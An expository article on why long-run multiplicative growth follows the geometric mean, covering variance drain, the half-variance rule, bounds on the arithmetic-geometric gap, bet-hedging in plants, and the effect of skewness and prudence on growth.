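# Variance, skewness and long-run growth: what the geometric-mean argument shows

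## Why is long-run growth a geometric mean?

Savings, share portfolios and populations grow by multiplication. Each period multiplies their size by some factor. When that factor varies at random, the arithmetic mean of the factors gives the growth of expected wealth, which is the average over all possible outcomes. The geometric mean gives the growth that nearly every investor or population experiences in the long run, and it is lower than the arithmetic mean unless the factor never varies. According to the geometric-mean argument, someone who wants the fastest long-run growth should therefore choose the option with the highest geometric mean, even if another option has a higher arithmetic mean.

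Gamblers, economists and evolutionary biologists all use the geometric-mean argument, mostly to explain why it can be worth giving up some average return for less variation. That advice is usually right, but the exceptions depend on more than the amount of variation. A gamble with rare large gains and one with rare large losses can vary equally and still produce different growth rates.

### The multiplicative process

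Let W(t) stand for wealth, or population size, after t rounds. The growth factor r(t) is the number by which wealth multiplies in one round, so that 1.1 means a gain of 10%. Then

W(t+1) = r(t) · W(t).

In the basic model the growth factors are independent draws from one fixed distribution: the chances are the same in every round, and no round influences another. After T rounds wealth is the starting amount times a product of T random factors,

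W(T) = W(0) · r(0) · r(1) · … · r(T−1).

The arithmetic mean μ is the probability-weighted average of the growth factors. Because the draws are independent, the expected value of their product is the product of their expected values, so expected wealth after T rounds is μ^T times the starting amount.

The fate of one investor takes another step. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by T gives the growth of log wealth per round:

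(1/T) · ln[W(T)/W(0)] = (1/T) · [ln r(0) + ln r(1) + … + ln r(T−1)].

The right-hand side is an average of T independent draws of ln r. By the law of large numbers, it converges with probability one to its expected value, E[ln r], as long as that expectation is finite. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) derive the result this way in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*. E[ln r] is the long-run growth rate. Its exponential, G = exp(E[ln r]), is the geometric mean, the constant factor that would give the same long-run growth. With n equally likely factors, G is the nth root of their product. With unequal probabilities, G is the product of the factors, each raised to the power of its probability.

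Authors define the geometric mean differently. Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny (2023), in *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty*, use the term for E[ln r], while Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, follow the usual practice of using it for the exponential of E[ln r]. Both definitions rank options the same way. According to Lacoste and colleagues, a population with a higher long-run growth rate than another will almost certainly outnumber it exponentially.

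### Average wealth and typical wealth

Suppose many gamblers each start with $1 and bet all their money on a fair coin every round. Heads multiplies wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, treat this as the standard example of the gap between the two averages.

The arithmetic mean is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But over many rounds a gambler gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10% every two rounds. The geometric mean is √0.9, or 0.949, and the long-run growth rate is ln 0.949, or −0.053 per round.

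| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth | Gamblers with more than their $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.63 | $0.59 | 38% |
| 100 | $131.50 | $0.005 | 14% |
| 1,000 | $1.5 × 10²¹ | $1.3 × 10⁻²³ | about 0.01% |

The median is the wealth of the gambler in the middle, with half the crowd richer and half poorer. Here, that gambler has had equal numbers of heads and tails.

The average can rise while the median falls, as two rounds show. The four equally likely sequences leave a gambler with $2.25, $0.90, $0.90 or $0.36. The average is $1.1025, which is 1.05 squared, but three gamblers in four have lost money. The whole gain in the average comes from the one who threw two heads. With more rounds, big winners become rarer, but their winnings grow fast enough to keep raising the average.

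After 100 rounds, a gambler needs at least 62 heads to hold the average of $131.50 or more, and only about 1% of gamblers throw that many. More than half of all the money belongs to the roughly one in 62,000 gamblers with 71 heads or more, each of whom has over a million dollars. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) describes the same pattern for this coin, with almost all agents ending with negligible wealth and the few whose wealth grows exponentially dominating the average. This imbalance also makes the average hard to check by simulation. *Random multiplicative processes* warns that rare events in the tail govern the average of a product, while the most probable events are likely to dominate a simulation. A simulation of 1,000 gamblers over 100 rounds will almost certainly include nobody with 71 heads, and its average will usually fall far short of $131.50.

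Young (2009), in *Large deviations*, illustrates the extreme case of this effect with a factor that is either 0 or 2 with equal chance. After N rounds, the product is 0 for all but one of the 2^N possible sequences, and 2^N for the remaining one. The mean of the product is exactly 1, but its most probable value is 0. The geometric mean is also 0, because a single zero factor makes the whole product zero.

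The law of large numbers fixes the growth rate in the long run, but not over any particular horizon. For the coin, the logarithm of wealth after 100 rounds has an expected value of −5.27 and a standard deviation of 4.58. Because the downward drift is only a little larger than the spread, 14% of gamblers are still ahead. The drift grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the spread only in proportion to its square root, so the drift eventually becomes much larger than the spread. When two gambles have similar geometric means, it can take a very long time for the difference in their drifts to outgrow the spread.

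The result also depends on compounding. Peters and Gell-Mann apply the same sequence of coin tosses to a gamble that wins 50 cents or loses 40 cents each round, whatever the gambler's current wealth. Gains and losses then add instead of multiplying, so by the law of large numbers, a typical gambler's average gain over many rounds is close to the expected value of 5 cents a round.

### Variance, skewness, shape and concavity

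The variance σ² is the average squared deviation from the arithmetic mean, and its square root σ is the standard deviation. The coin's two factors each lie 0.45 from their mean of 1.05, so σ = 0.45 and σ² = 0.2025. In *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, Stearns (2000) gives an example with reproduction in place of money. One lineage alternates between 2 and 3 offspring per parent, and another alternates between 1 and 4. Both average 2.5, but the first has a variance of 0.25 and a geometric mean of 2.449, while the second has a variance of 2.25 and a geometric mean of 2.0. After six generations, the first lineage has 216 descendants for each founder and the second has 64.

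A gamble's shape is the distribution that remains after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. All three gambles above have the same shape, +1 or −1 with equal chance, so they differ only in mean and standard deviation.

The skewness S of a distribution is m₃/σ³, where the third central moment m₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. Cubing keeps the sign of a deviation and gives most weight to the largest ones, so S is positive when the rare outcomes are large gains (a right-skewed gamble) and negative when they are large losses (left-skewed). The coin has S = 0. *The Two Faces of Fitness*, by the philosopher Elliott Sober (2001), retells a left-skewed example from the biologists Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in which a population multiplies by 1.1 in nine years out of ten, on average, and by 0.3 in the other one. Its mean factor is 1.02. The deviations are +0.08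 and −0.72, which gives σ² = 0.0576 and S = −2.67. The geometric mean is 0.966, so the population almost certainly dies out even though its expected size rises by 2% a year.

Reflecting this gamble about its mean gives a right-skewed gamble, with a factor of 0.94 nine times in ten and 1.74 otherwise. The mean and variance are still 1.02 and 0.0576, but S is now +2.67. Someone who looks only at mean and variance cannot tell the two populations apart.

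The geometric mean falls below the arithmetic mean because the logarithm is concave. A function is concave if the straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. The logarithm's graph also has no straight segments, so a step down always lowers the logarithm more than an equal step up raises it. Starting from the coin's mean of 1.05, a step up to 1.5 adds 0.357 to the logarithm, while a step down to 0.6 subtracts 0.560. The average of ln r must therefore lie below ln 1.05. More generally, by Jensen's inequality, which Starrfelt and Kokko apply to fitness, the expected value of a concave function is at most the function evaluated at the expected value. For the logarithm, E[ln r] ≤ ln μ, and so G ≤ μ, with equality only when the growth factor is constant.

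### The same ranking for different reasons

An investor with log utility values an outcome by the logarithm of the wealth it leaves. For a gamble that multiplies wealth by r, expected log wealth after one round is

E[ln W(1)] = ln W(0) + E[ln r].

Starting wealth is the same whichever option the investor picks, so a log-utility investor's choice depends only on E[ln r]. Since G = exp(E[ln r]) increases with E[ln r], both measures rank the options in the same order. Repeating the same gamble for T rounds multiplies E[ln r] by T, which does not change the order. The log-utility investor and the growth maximiser both refuse the coin, since E[ln r] is −0.053 for playing and 0 for staying out.

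The idea has at least three starting points. One is a puzzle that Daniel Bernoulli took up in 1738 from his cousin Nicolas. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first throw, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Paul's expected payment is infinite, yet Nicolas observed that any reasonable man would gladly sell the chance for twenty ducats. Bernoulli's paper, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), assumes that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. Adding up such gains gives a logarithm, so the value of a gamble is the geometric mean of the possible final fortunes minus the starting fortune. Paul's chance is then worth two ducats to a man who owns nothing and about six to a man who owns a thousand. The argument doesn't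 depend on repeated bets. A player with 100 ducats who stakes 50 at even odds on a single toss already holds a position worth √(50 × 150), or just under 87 ducats.

Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) came out of communication engineering. Claude Shannon had defined the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information, and Kelly wanted to interpret that rate in cases where nobody encodes messages. He imagined a gambler who receives the results of chance events over a noisy private wire while bets are still open. Staking everything on every bet maximises the gambler's expected capital but leads to ruin with probability one. Kelly therefore maximised the exponential growth rate of capital, which gives a formula for the best stake. He showed that at fair odds the maximum growth rate equals Shannon's rate.

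Lewontin and Cohen showed that a population's expected size can grow without limit even though the population is nearly certain to go extinct. Stearns notes that they acknowledged a debt to economics, and that later biologists also trace the idea to Dempster in 1955 and to Haldane and Jayakar in 1963. Dan Cohen had already worked out, in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966), what fraction of an annual plant's seeds should germinate each year to maximise long-term growth.

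Bernoulli and Kelly used the logarithm for different reasons. Bernoulli made a claim about what money is worth to people, which applies to a single bet and which someone with other tastes can reject. Kelly's reason was that "it is the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets", and he denied that the gambler's valuation of money had anything to do with it. He added that if the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should maximise expected value.

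Maximising expected log utility and maximising long-run growth lead to the same choices for gambles that compound, but can lead to different choices elsewhere. Someone with $1 and log utility refuses a single bet that wins 50 cents or loses 40. A growth maximiser who will meet that bet every week, at the same stakes and with enough credit to cover the losses, accepts it. Peters and Adamou state that maximising expected utility and maximising long-run growth agree when the utility function matches the transformation under which wealth has steady increments that can be averaged. That transformation is linear for additive gambles and logarithmic for multiplicative ones. Peters and Adamou conclude that a change in how wealth evolves should change the risks people appear willing to take, which an experiment can test. Whether people ought to maximise growth is a separate dispute.

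## Why does variance lower long-run growth?

The logarithm is concave, so the geometric mean is below the arithmetic mean. For the same reason, a gamble grows more slowly when its outcomes move further apart around the same mean. This always holds for a mean-preserving spread, and for any gamble whose standard deviation grows while its mean and shape stay the same. But if two gambles have the same mean and different variances, the one with the higher variance doesn't always grow more slowly.

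### Mean-preserving spreads

A mean-preserving spread moves probability from the centre of a distribution towards its tails and leaves the arithmetic mean unchanged. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, proved that a spread is equivalent to adding noise. If r is a gamble and ε is a random amount whose expected value is zero whatever value r takes, then the distribution of r + ε is a mean-preserving spread of the distribution of r.

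Suppose a gamble multiplies wealth by 0.9 or 1.1 with equal chance, and we replace each outcome with a lottery that has the same average. The lottery replacing 0.9 gives 0.5 with probability 60% and 1.5 with probability 40%. The lottery replacing 1.1 gives 0.5 with probability 40% and 1.5 with probability 60%. The new gamble multiplies wealth by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, and its mean is still 1.

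Jensen's inequality shows what the noise does to growth. For any given value of r, the expected value of r + ε is r, so the concavity of the logarithm gives

E[ln(r + ε) | r] ≤ ln r.

Averaging both sides over the values of r gives E[ln(r + ε)] ≤ E[ln r]. The inequality is strict unless the noise is always zero, because the logarithm has no straight segments. In the example, the noise lowers the expected logarithm from −0.005 to −0.144 and the geometric mean from 0.995 to 0.866.

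The proof uses only concavity, so it applies to any concave utility function as well as to growth. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that everyone with such a function prefers r to r + ε. They also proved the converse. If everyone with a concave utility function prefers one gamble to another with the same mean, the worse gamble has the same distribution as the better one plus noise.

Noise of this kind always raises the variance by exactly the variance of the noise. But a gamble can have the same mean as another and a higher variance without being a spread of it. In that case, according to Rothschild and Stiglitz, some risk-averse people prefer one gamble and some the other. They also showed that for any concave utility function that isn't quadratic, there are two gambles with equal means where the one with lower variance has lower expected utility. The logarithm isn't quadratic, so comparing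 variances can't settle which gamble grows faster without some further condition.

### The same shape with a larger standard deviation

One sufficient condition is that the two gambles have the same shape. Write the growth factor as r = μ + σZ, where Z has mean 0 and variance 1 and describes the shape. Hold μ and Z fixed and let σ vary, over the range in which the growth factor stays positive. The long-run growth rate is then a function of σ alone,

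h(σ) = E[ln(μ + σZ)],

with derivatives

h′(σ) = E[Z/(μ + σZ)] and h″(σ) = −E[Z²/(μ + σZ)²].

At σ = 0 the slope of growth with respect to σ is E[Z]/μ, which is zero because Z has mean zero. The second derivative is minus the average of a square, so it is negative. The slope is therefore negative for every σ above zero, and every increase in σ lowers growth. The argument does not depend on the skewness of Z.

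The same result follows without calculus. The gamble with the smaller standard deviation, σ₁, is equivalent to putting a share σ₁/σ₂ of wealth into the gamble with the larger standard deviation, σ₂, and the rest into an asset that multiplies by μ for certain. Because the logarithm is concave, this blend's growth rate is at least the weighted average of the growth rates of its two parts. The certain asset grows faster than the σ₂ gamble, so the blend does too.

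The table gives the geometric mean of gambles with an arithmetic mean of 1 and three shapes. The left-skewed gamble has the same shape as Lewontin and Cohen's population, with a factor σ/3 above the mean nine times in ten and 3σ below it otherwise. The right-skewed gamble is its mirror image, and the symmetric gamble is equally likely to be σ above or σ below the mean.

| σ | Left-skewed (S = −2.67) | Symmetric (S = 0) | Right-skewed (S = +2.67) |
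|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9939 | 0.9950 | 0.9957 |
| 0.2 | 0.9670 | 0.9798 | 0.9850 |
| 0.3 | 0.8655 | 0.9539 | 0.9698 |

The geometric mean falls down every column. The differences along each row come from skewness.

*Navigating Uncertainty* (2024), which deals with populations in random environments, describes the gain from reducing variance when skewness is zero as the basis of bet-hedging theory. It also recommends reducing variance when skewness is negative, but suggests that the best strategy might be to seek variance when skewness is positive. A higher-variance gamble can't grow faster than one with the same mean and shape, as the right-hand column illustrates, so at equal means the suggestion can hold only if the gambles' shapes differ.

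Economists know the equal-shape condition from a debate about when mean and standard deviation are enough to rank risky options. Meyer, in *Two Moment Decision Models and Expected Utility Maximization*, explains that they are enough, whatever the utility function, if the options are shifted and stretched versions of one another. Many had assumed that either utility had to be quadratic or outcomes had to be normally distributed. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy the condition, but lognormal distributions don't. The condition always holds for an investor who divides savings between cash and a single risky asset, since a larger stake stretches the distribution of returns without changing its shape. It usually fails with two risky assets, because different mixtures generally have different shapes.

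Sinn (1990), in *Expected Utility, μ-σ Preferences, and Linear Distribution Classes*, describes how much extra mean a risk-averse person needs to accept more standard deviation. On a graph with σ on the horizontal axis and μ on the vertical axis, a curve through equally good gambles starts out horizontal and bends upwards. For a growth maximiser, the horizontal start reflects h′(0) = 0, meaning that the first small amount of variation requires almost no extra mean. An even-chance gamble between μ + σ and μ − σ has a geometric mean of √(μ² − σ²), so keeping the geometric mean at 1 requires an arithmetic mean of √(1 + σ²). That is 1.005 when σ is 0.1, 1.020 when σ is 0.2, and 1.077 when σ is 0.4. Each doubling of the standard deviation roughly quadruples the extra mean needed.

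### The half-variance rule

The quadrupling comes from the variance, which enters growth through the second term of a Taylor series. Write the growth factor as r = μ(1 + x), where x = (r − μ)/μ is the deviation from the mean as a fraction of the mean. Then E[x] = 0 and E[x²] = σ²/μ². The series for the logarithm is

ln(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + x³/3 − x⁴/4 + …,

which converges for x above −1 and up to 1, that is, for growth factors up to twice the mean. Starrfelt and Kokko derive the rule by keeping the first two terms and taking expected values:

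E[ln r] = ln μ + E[ln(1 + x)] ≈ ln μ + E[x] − E[x²]/2 = ln μ − σ²/(2μ²).

Taking exponentials gives G ≈ μ · exp(−σ²/(2μ²)). For small y, e^(−y) is close to 1 − y, so

G ≈ μ(1 − σ²/(2μ²)) = μ − σ²/(2μ).

The half-variance rule approximates the geometric mean as G ≈ μ − σ²/2 when the mean μ is close to 1, as it is for most investments over a short period. This is why people in finance speak of losing half the variance.

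The loss from variance can be a large share of a small average gain. Rodin (2014), in *Variance and the Inequality of Arithmetic and Geometric Means*, quotes estimates for the S&P 500 between January 1950 and July 2012 of 1.0003 for the mean daily growth factor and 0.0098 for its standard deviation. The approximate daily loss, half the variance, is 0.000048, about a sixth of the mean daily gain. Over 252 trading days, the arithmetic mean compounds to a gain of 7.9% and the approximate geometric mean to 6.6%.

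The rule approximates both a logarithm and an exponential, and both approximations get worse as σ/μ increases. The table compares the rule with the exact geometric mean for pairs of equally likely factors. *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment* (Frank, 2011) uses the last pair in an example where a parent has three offspring, each of whom has one.

| Factors | μ | σ | Half-variance rule | Exact geometric mean |
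|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.99500 | 0.99499 |
| 0.6 and 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 0.954 | 0.949 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.866 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.732 |

Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the variance by 25 and the rule's error by about 700. Frank's factors, 1 and 3, are double 0.5 and 1.5, so the rule overstates the geometric mean of each pair by the same 1%.

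These pairs are all symmetric, which makes the rule look more accurate than it is for skewed gambles. The first term it omits, x³/3, brings in the third central moment and can matter a great deal when a gamble is strongly skewed. For the left-skewed gamble with σ = 0.3, the rule gives 0.955, but the exact geometric mean is 0.865.

Becker (2012), in *The Variance Drain and Jensen's Inequality*, follows the mathematician Otto Hölder in replacing the approximation with an exact formula that holds for any distribution of returns. One exact version is

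ln μ − E[ln r] = σ²/(2ξ²),

where ξ is some number between the smallest and the largest growth factor. Using the rule amounts to guessing that ξ equals the mean. For the pair 0.5 and 1.5 the guess is fairly good, since the true ξ is 0.93. Finding ξ requires the geometric mean, so the formula can't replace the calculation. But if we know the range of the growth factors, we also know the range of ξ, and that is enough to put firm limits on the cost of variance.

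### When variance settles the comparison

In 1978 Cartwright and Field, in *A refinement of the Arithmetic Mean-Geometric Mean inequality*, published limits of this kind for the gap between the two means. Xia (2008), in *A Refinement of Jensen's Inequality*, states their theorem in full. If every growth factor lies between a and b, with a above zero, then whatever the probabilities,

σ²/(2b) ≤ μ − G ≤ σ²/(2a).

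The half-variance rule uses μ where the bounds use b and a, so its estimate always lies between them. For the factors 0.9 and 1.1, the geometric mean must lie between 0.9944 and 0.9955. For 0.5 and 1.5, the range is much wider, from 0.75 to 0.917. According to Gao (2017), in *On a result of Cartwright and Field*, the constant one half is the best possible in both bounds. This is because, when a gamble's range is very narrow, a, b and μ are almost equal and the gap is almost exactly σ²/(2μ).

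Xia proves a more general theorem for a class of increasing concave functions, using the same kind of induction as Cartwright and Field. Xia proves the two-outcome case with calculus. With more outcomes, Xia shows that the probabilities that come closest to breaking the inequality must give at least one outcome zero probability. That outcome can be dropped, and repeating the step reduces the problem to two outcomes.

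The bounds settle a comparison between two gambles, A and B, if the lowest geometric mean they allow for A is above the highest they allow for B. Suppose the means are equal and A has the smaller variance. A loses at most its variance divided by twice its smallest factor, and B loses at least its variance divided by twice its largest. So A certainly grows faster if

(variance of B)/(variance of A) > (largest factor of B)/(smallest factor of A).

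*How does the difference between the arithmetic and geometric mean depend on variance?* (Martin 2025) shows how much larger the variance must be to guarantee slower growth at the same mean. If all the growth factors lie between 0.9 and 1.1, a variance 1.23 times as large is enough. If they lie between 0.5 and 1.5, the variance must be more than three times as large. If the smallest factor is close to zero, the required ratio becomes so large that no realistic difference in variance can guarantee this.

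Rodin derives limits on the geometric mean that depend on the number of outcomes instead of their range. Among all sets of n equally likely positive factors with a given mean and variance, the geometric mean is highest when all the factors but one are equal and below the mean. It is lowest when all but one are equal and above the mean, provided σ/μ is less than 1/√(n − 1). If σ/μ is larger, the geometric mean can be arbitrarily close to zero. For ten factors, these extremes are the right-skewed and left-skewed shapes in the first table.

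That table therefore also shows when σ is enough to rank two sets of ten equally likely factors with a mean of 1 by their geometric means. With σ = 0.1 the geometric mean is at least 0.9939, and with σ = 0.2 it is at most 0.9850, so the set with σ = 0.1 always has the higher geometric mean. But the geometric mean can be as low as 0.9670 with σ = 0.2 and as high as 0.9698 with σ = 0.3, so the standard deviations alone aren't enough to rank those two sets.

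Martin took up the question because the 2020 edition of an international manual on consumer price indices mistakenly says that the gap between the arithmetic and geometric means of a set of price changes is greater when their variance is greater. Martin tested the claim by drawing 5,000 samples of ten numbers and checking how often, for two samples, the one with the larger variance had the smaller gap. This typically happened in about 1% of comparisons for numbers drawn evenly between 0.9 and 1.11, and about 13% for numbers between 0.25 and 4.

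Martin presents these figures as shares of the comparisons that the bounds don't settle. But the filter in the published code joins its two conditions with "or" instead of "and", so it keeps every comparison. Reversals can occur only in comparisons that the bounds don't settle, so their share of those must be at least as high as the published figures. Either way, ordering by variance is fairly reliable for numbers in a narrow range and much less reliable for numbers in a wide one.

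### How much average growth is worth giving up

So far the means have been equal, but in practice lower variance often comes with a lower mean. Biologists call this trade-off bet-hedging. *Non-genetic variability* (2020) defines it as accepting lower arithmetic mean fitness in exchange for higher geometric mean fitness, where fitness means reproductive success. Starrfelt and Kokko's strict definition also requires a lower arithmetic mean, so it excludes strategies that reduce variance without lowering the mean.

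Their main example, taken from Seger and Brockmann (1987), is an annual plant in a place where each year is equally likely to be dry or wet. An important assumption is that every plant meets the same weather in a given year. One genotype specialises in dry years, another specialises in wet years, and a generalist does moderately well in both. A mixed genotype produces some plants of each specialist type every year. The numbers in the table are fitnesses on an arbitrary scale, so a fitness of 1 might stand for 100 seeds per plant.

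| Genotype | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | σ | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0 | 0.785 |
| Mixed (44% dry-year plants) | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.02 | 0.795 |

The generalist has the lowest arithmetic mean of the four but outgrows both specialists. Over one dry year and one wet year, its numbers change by a factor of 0.785 × 0.785 = 0.616, while the wet-year specialist's change by a factor of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. This 2.7% advantage compounds every two years, so after 50 dry and 50 wet years the generalist has 3.8 times as many descendants per founder as the wet-year specialist.

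We can use the half-variance rule to estimate how much mean fitness the generalist can give up and still outgrow the wet-year specialist. The specialist has a mean fitness of 0.80 and a variance of 0.04, so variation reduces its growth by about 0.04/1.6 = 0.025, to that of a plant with a constant fitness of about 0.775. The generalist has a constant fitness of 0.785, which is 0.015 below the specialist's mean but about 0.010 above 0.775. With a constant fitness of 0.77, it would grow more slowly than the specialist.

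Removing all the variance is worth up to about (σ/μ)²/2 of the mean. That is 0.5% of the mean when σ is a tenth of μ, and 3% when σ is a quarter of μ, as for the wet-year specialist. When σ is half of μ, the rule gives 12.5%, and the exact figure for an even-chance gamble is 13.4%. Reducing the standard deviation from σ₁ to σ₂ is worth about (σ₁² − σ₂²)/(2μ). Halving it therefore gains about three quarters of what removing it entirely would gain, so it often makes sense to stop before the variance reaches zero.

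The mixed genotype does better than the generalist because it loses less mean fitness for nearly the same reduction in variance. Its dry-year plants do well when its wet-year plants do badly, so the average fitness of all its plants hardly changes from year to year. It gives up only 0.0044 of the wet-year specialist's mean fitness and cuts the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.02. Starrfelt and Kokko call the generalist a conservative bet-hedger and the mixed genotype a diversified one.

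If a fraction d of the plants are dry-year specialists, the genotype's fitness is 0.6 + 0.4d in a dry year and 1 − 0.42d in a wet one. Dry and wet years are equally likely, so the geometric mean is the square root of the product of these two values. It is largest, at 0.7954, when d = 0.148/0.336, or 0.44, the fraction in the table. A mixture with 49% dry-year plants would have the same fitness every year and so no variance, but its geometric mean would be slightly lower, at 0.7951. Moving from 44% to 49% gains only 0.0002 of growth by removing the variance, but lowers the arithmetic mean by 0.0005.

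## What does skewness add when mean and variance are equal?

Lewontin and Cohen's population has rare bad years, and its mirror image has rare good ones. The two have the same arithmetic mean and variance, so the half-variance rule gives both a geometric mean of 0.992. The exact geometric means are 0.966 for the original and 0.9997 for the mirror image. After a century at those rates, the original falls to about 3% of its starting size and the mirror image to about 97%.

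The original population has negative skewness and its mirror image has positive skewness. When the mean and variance are equal, more skewness usually means faster growth. This is always true for gambles with two outcomes, but there are exceptions with three or more, and some are large.

### The cubic approximation

The half-variance rule keeps the first two terms of the series for ln(1 + x), where x is the deviation from the mean as a fraction of the mean. The next term is x³/3, and the expected value of x³ is m₃/μ³. Keeping this term gives

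E[ln r] ≈ ln μ − σ²/(2μ²) + m₃/(3μ³).

Taking exponentials, and replacing e^y with 1 + y as before, gives the cubic approximation:

G ≈ μ − σ²/(2μ) + m₃/(3μ²).

Replacing e^y with 1 + y drops a term in σ⁴, which is no larger than the fourth-order terms already missing from the series. Since m₃ = Sσ³, the last term can also be written as Sσ³/(3μ²), as in *Navigating Uncertainty*.

The skewness term is 2Sσ/(3μ) times the size of the variance term. Skewness therefore changes the growth lost to variance by about 7% when σ is a tenth of the mean and S is 1, and by 53% when σ is 0.3 of the mean and S is 2.67. It matters most for gambles that are widely spread relative to their mean and very lopsided.

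The plus sign comes from the third derivative of the logarithm. For any smooth utility function u, the same expansion is

E[u(r)] ≈ u(μ) + u″(μ)σ²/2 + u‴(μ)m₃/6.

For the logarithm, u″(μ) = −1/μ² and u‴(μ) = 2/μ³. The second derivative is negative because the logarithm is concave. The third is positive because the curve straightens out as wealth rises, so a swing of a given size reduces growth less when wealth is higher. The signs keep alternating in later terms. *Geometric Mean Approximations of Individual Security and Portfolio Performance* (1969) accordingly relates the geometric mean positively to the mean and skewness, and negatively to the variance and kurtosis, a measure based on the fourth powers of the deviations.

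### Prudence

Economists call a positive third derivative of utility prudence. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, chose the word to suggest "the propensity to prepare and forearm oneself" against uncertainty, whereas risk aversion is how much a person dislikes uncertainty. Earlier economists had shown that people save more this year in response to an uncertain income next year if their marginal utility, the value of one more dollar, is a convex function of wealth. Marginal utility is the first derivative of utility, so it is convex when the third derivative is positive.

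Kimball measures the strength of this motive by −u‴/u″, just as −u″/u′ measures risk aversion. For log utility, prudence is 2/x and risk aversion is 1/x, where x is wealth. Suppose someone with log utility expects to spend 1 unit next year, then learns that the amount will be either 1.3 or 0.7 with equal chance. The uncertainty lowers expected utility by as much as a certain loss of 0.046 would. But it raises expected marginal utility from 1 to 1.099, as much as a certain loss of 0.09 would. The person therefore saves as if next year's spending were 9% lower.

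Prudence can also be defined without derivatives. Ebert and Wiesen (2009), in *An experimental methodology testing for prudence and third-order preferences*, take such a definition from Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger. A person has an even chance of losing a fixed sum and must also accept a second risk, with an average of zero, either when they lose the sum or when they don't. Someone who always prefers to face the second risk when they don't lose the sum is prudent. Within expected utility theory, this definition is equivalent to a positive third derivative of the utility function.

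The same choice arises with growth factors. Suppose a gamble multiplies wealth by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance, and a second coin toss raises or lowers the factor by 0.2 after only one of those outcomes. If the second toss follows the good outcome, the final factor is 0.9 three times in four and 1.3 otherwise. If it follows the bad outcome, the final factor is 1.1 three times in four and 0.7 otherwise. Both gambles have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.03, but the first has a skewness of +1.15 and a geometric mean of 0.987, while the second has a skewness of −1.15 and a geometric mean of 0.982. The geometric means differ because the second toss lowers the expected logarithm by 0.017 when the factor is 1.1 and by 0.025 when it is 0.9.

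Ebert and Wiesen put choices of this kind to 72 people in a laboratory. About 65% of the choices were prudent. They classified 47% of the participants as prudent and 8% as imprudent, based on how many prudent choices each person made. The experiment also included simpler choices between two-outcome gambles with opposite skewness, and people's answers to the two kinds of question didn't match. Preferring skewness is a weaker requirement than prudence, because a prudent person has to prefer facing the second risk in the better case whatever that risk looks like, including when this choice raises kurtosis. A growth maximiser is prudent, because the third derivative of the logarithm is positive at every level of wealth.

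Ebert (2015), in *On skewed risks in economic models and experiments*, connects prudence to skewness in the saving problem. Many serious risks in life are left-skewed, with a small chance of a large loss, and Ebert shows that such risks create a very strong motive for precautionary saving.

### Three gambles with the same mean and variance

Each gamble in the table has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the half-variance rule gives 0.955 for all three.

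| Gamble | Growth factors | S | Cubic approximation | Exact geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-skewed | 1.9 with probability 10%, otherwise 0.9 | +2.67 | 0.979 | 0.970 |
| Symmetric | 1.3 or 0.7 with equal chance | 0 | 0.955 | 0.954 |
| Left-skewed | 0.1 with probability 10%, otherwise 1.1 | −2.67 | 0.931 | 0.865 |

The cubic approximation ranks the gambles correctly but makes the effects of positive and negative skewness equal in size, at 0.024 each. The right-skewed gamble's geometric mean is actually only 0.016 higher than the symmetric gamble's, while the left-skewed gamble's is 0.088 lower. Positive skewness can at most recover the 0.046 that the symmetric gamble loses to variance, because the geometric mean can't exceed the arithmetic mean. Negative skewness can bring the geometric mean close to 0, because the lower factor approaches 0 as the skewness of a two-outcome gamble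 with this mean and standard deviation falls towards its lowest possible value, about −3.033.

The approximation is worst for the left-skewed gamble because of its factor of 0.1 (x = −0.9). The exact logarithm is −2.303, but the first three terms of the series, −0.9, −0.405 and −0.243, add up to only −1.548. Every missing term is also negative, so the errors accumulate, and it takes about 30 terms to bring the estimated geometric mean within 0.001 of the true value. For the right-skewed gamble's factor of 1.9 (x = +0.9), the missing terms alternate in sign and mostly cancel, leaving an error of 0.096 in the logarithm instead of 0.755. Each of these large deviations has a probability of 10%, so the error in the long-run growth rate is about 0.01 for the right-skewed gamble and 0.075 for the left-skewed one.

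Skewness also accounts for only part of the difference in growth rate between the left-skewed and right-skewed gambles. Ebert and Wiesen prove that when two such gambles are mirror images, all their even standardised moments are equal and all their odd ones have opposite signs. The gap between their growth rates must therefore come entirely from the third, fifth, seventh and higher odd moments. The gap here is 0.114 per round, and the third moment contributes 0.048 of it, or 42%.

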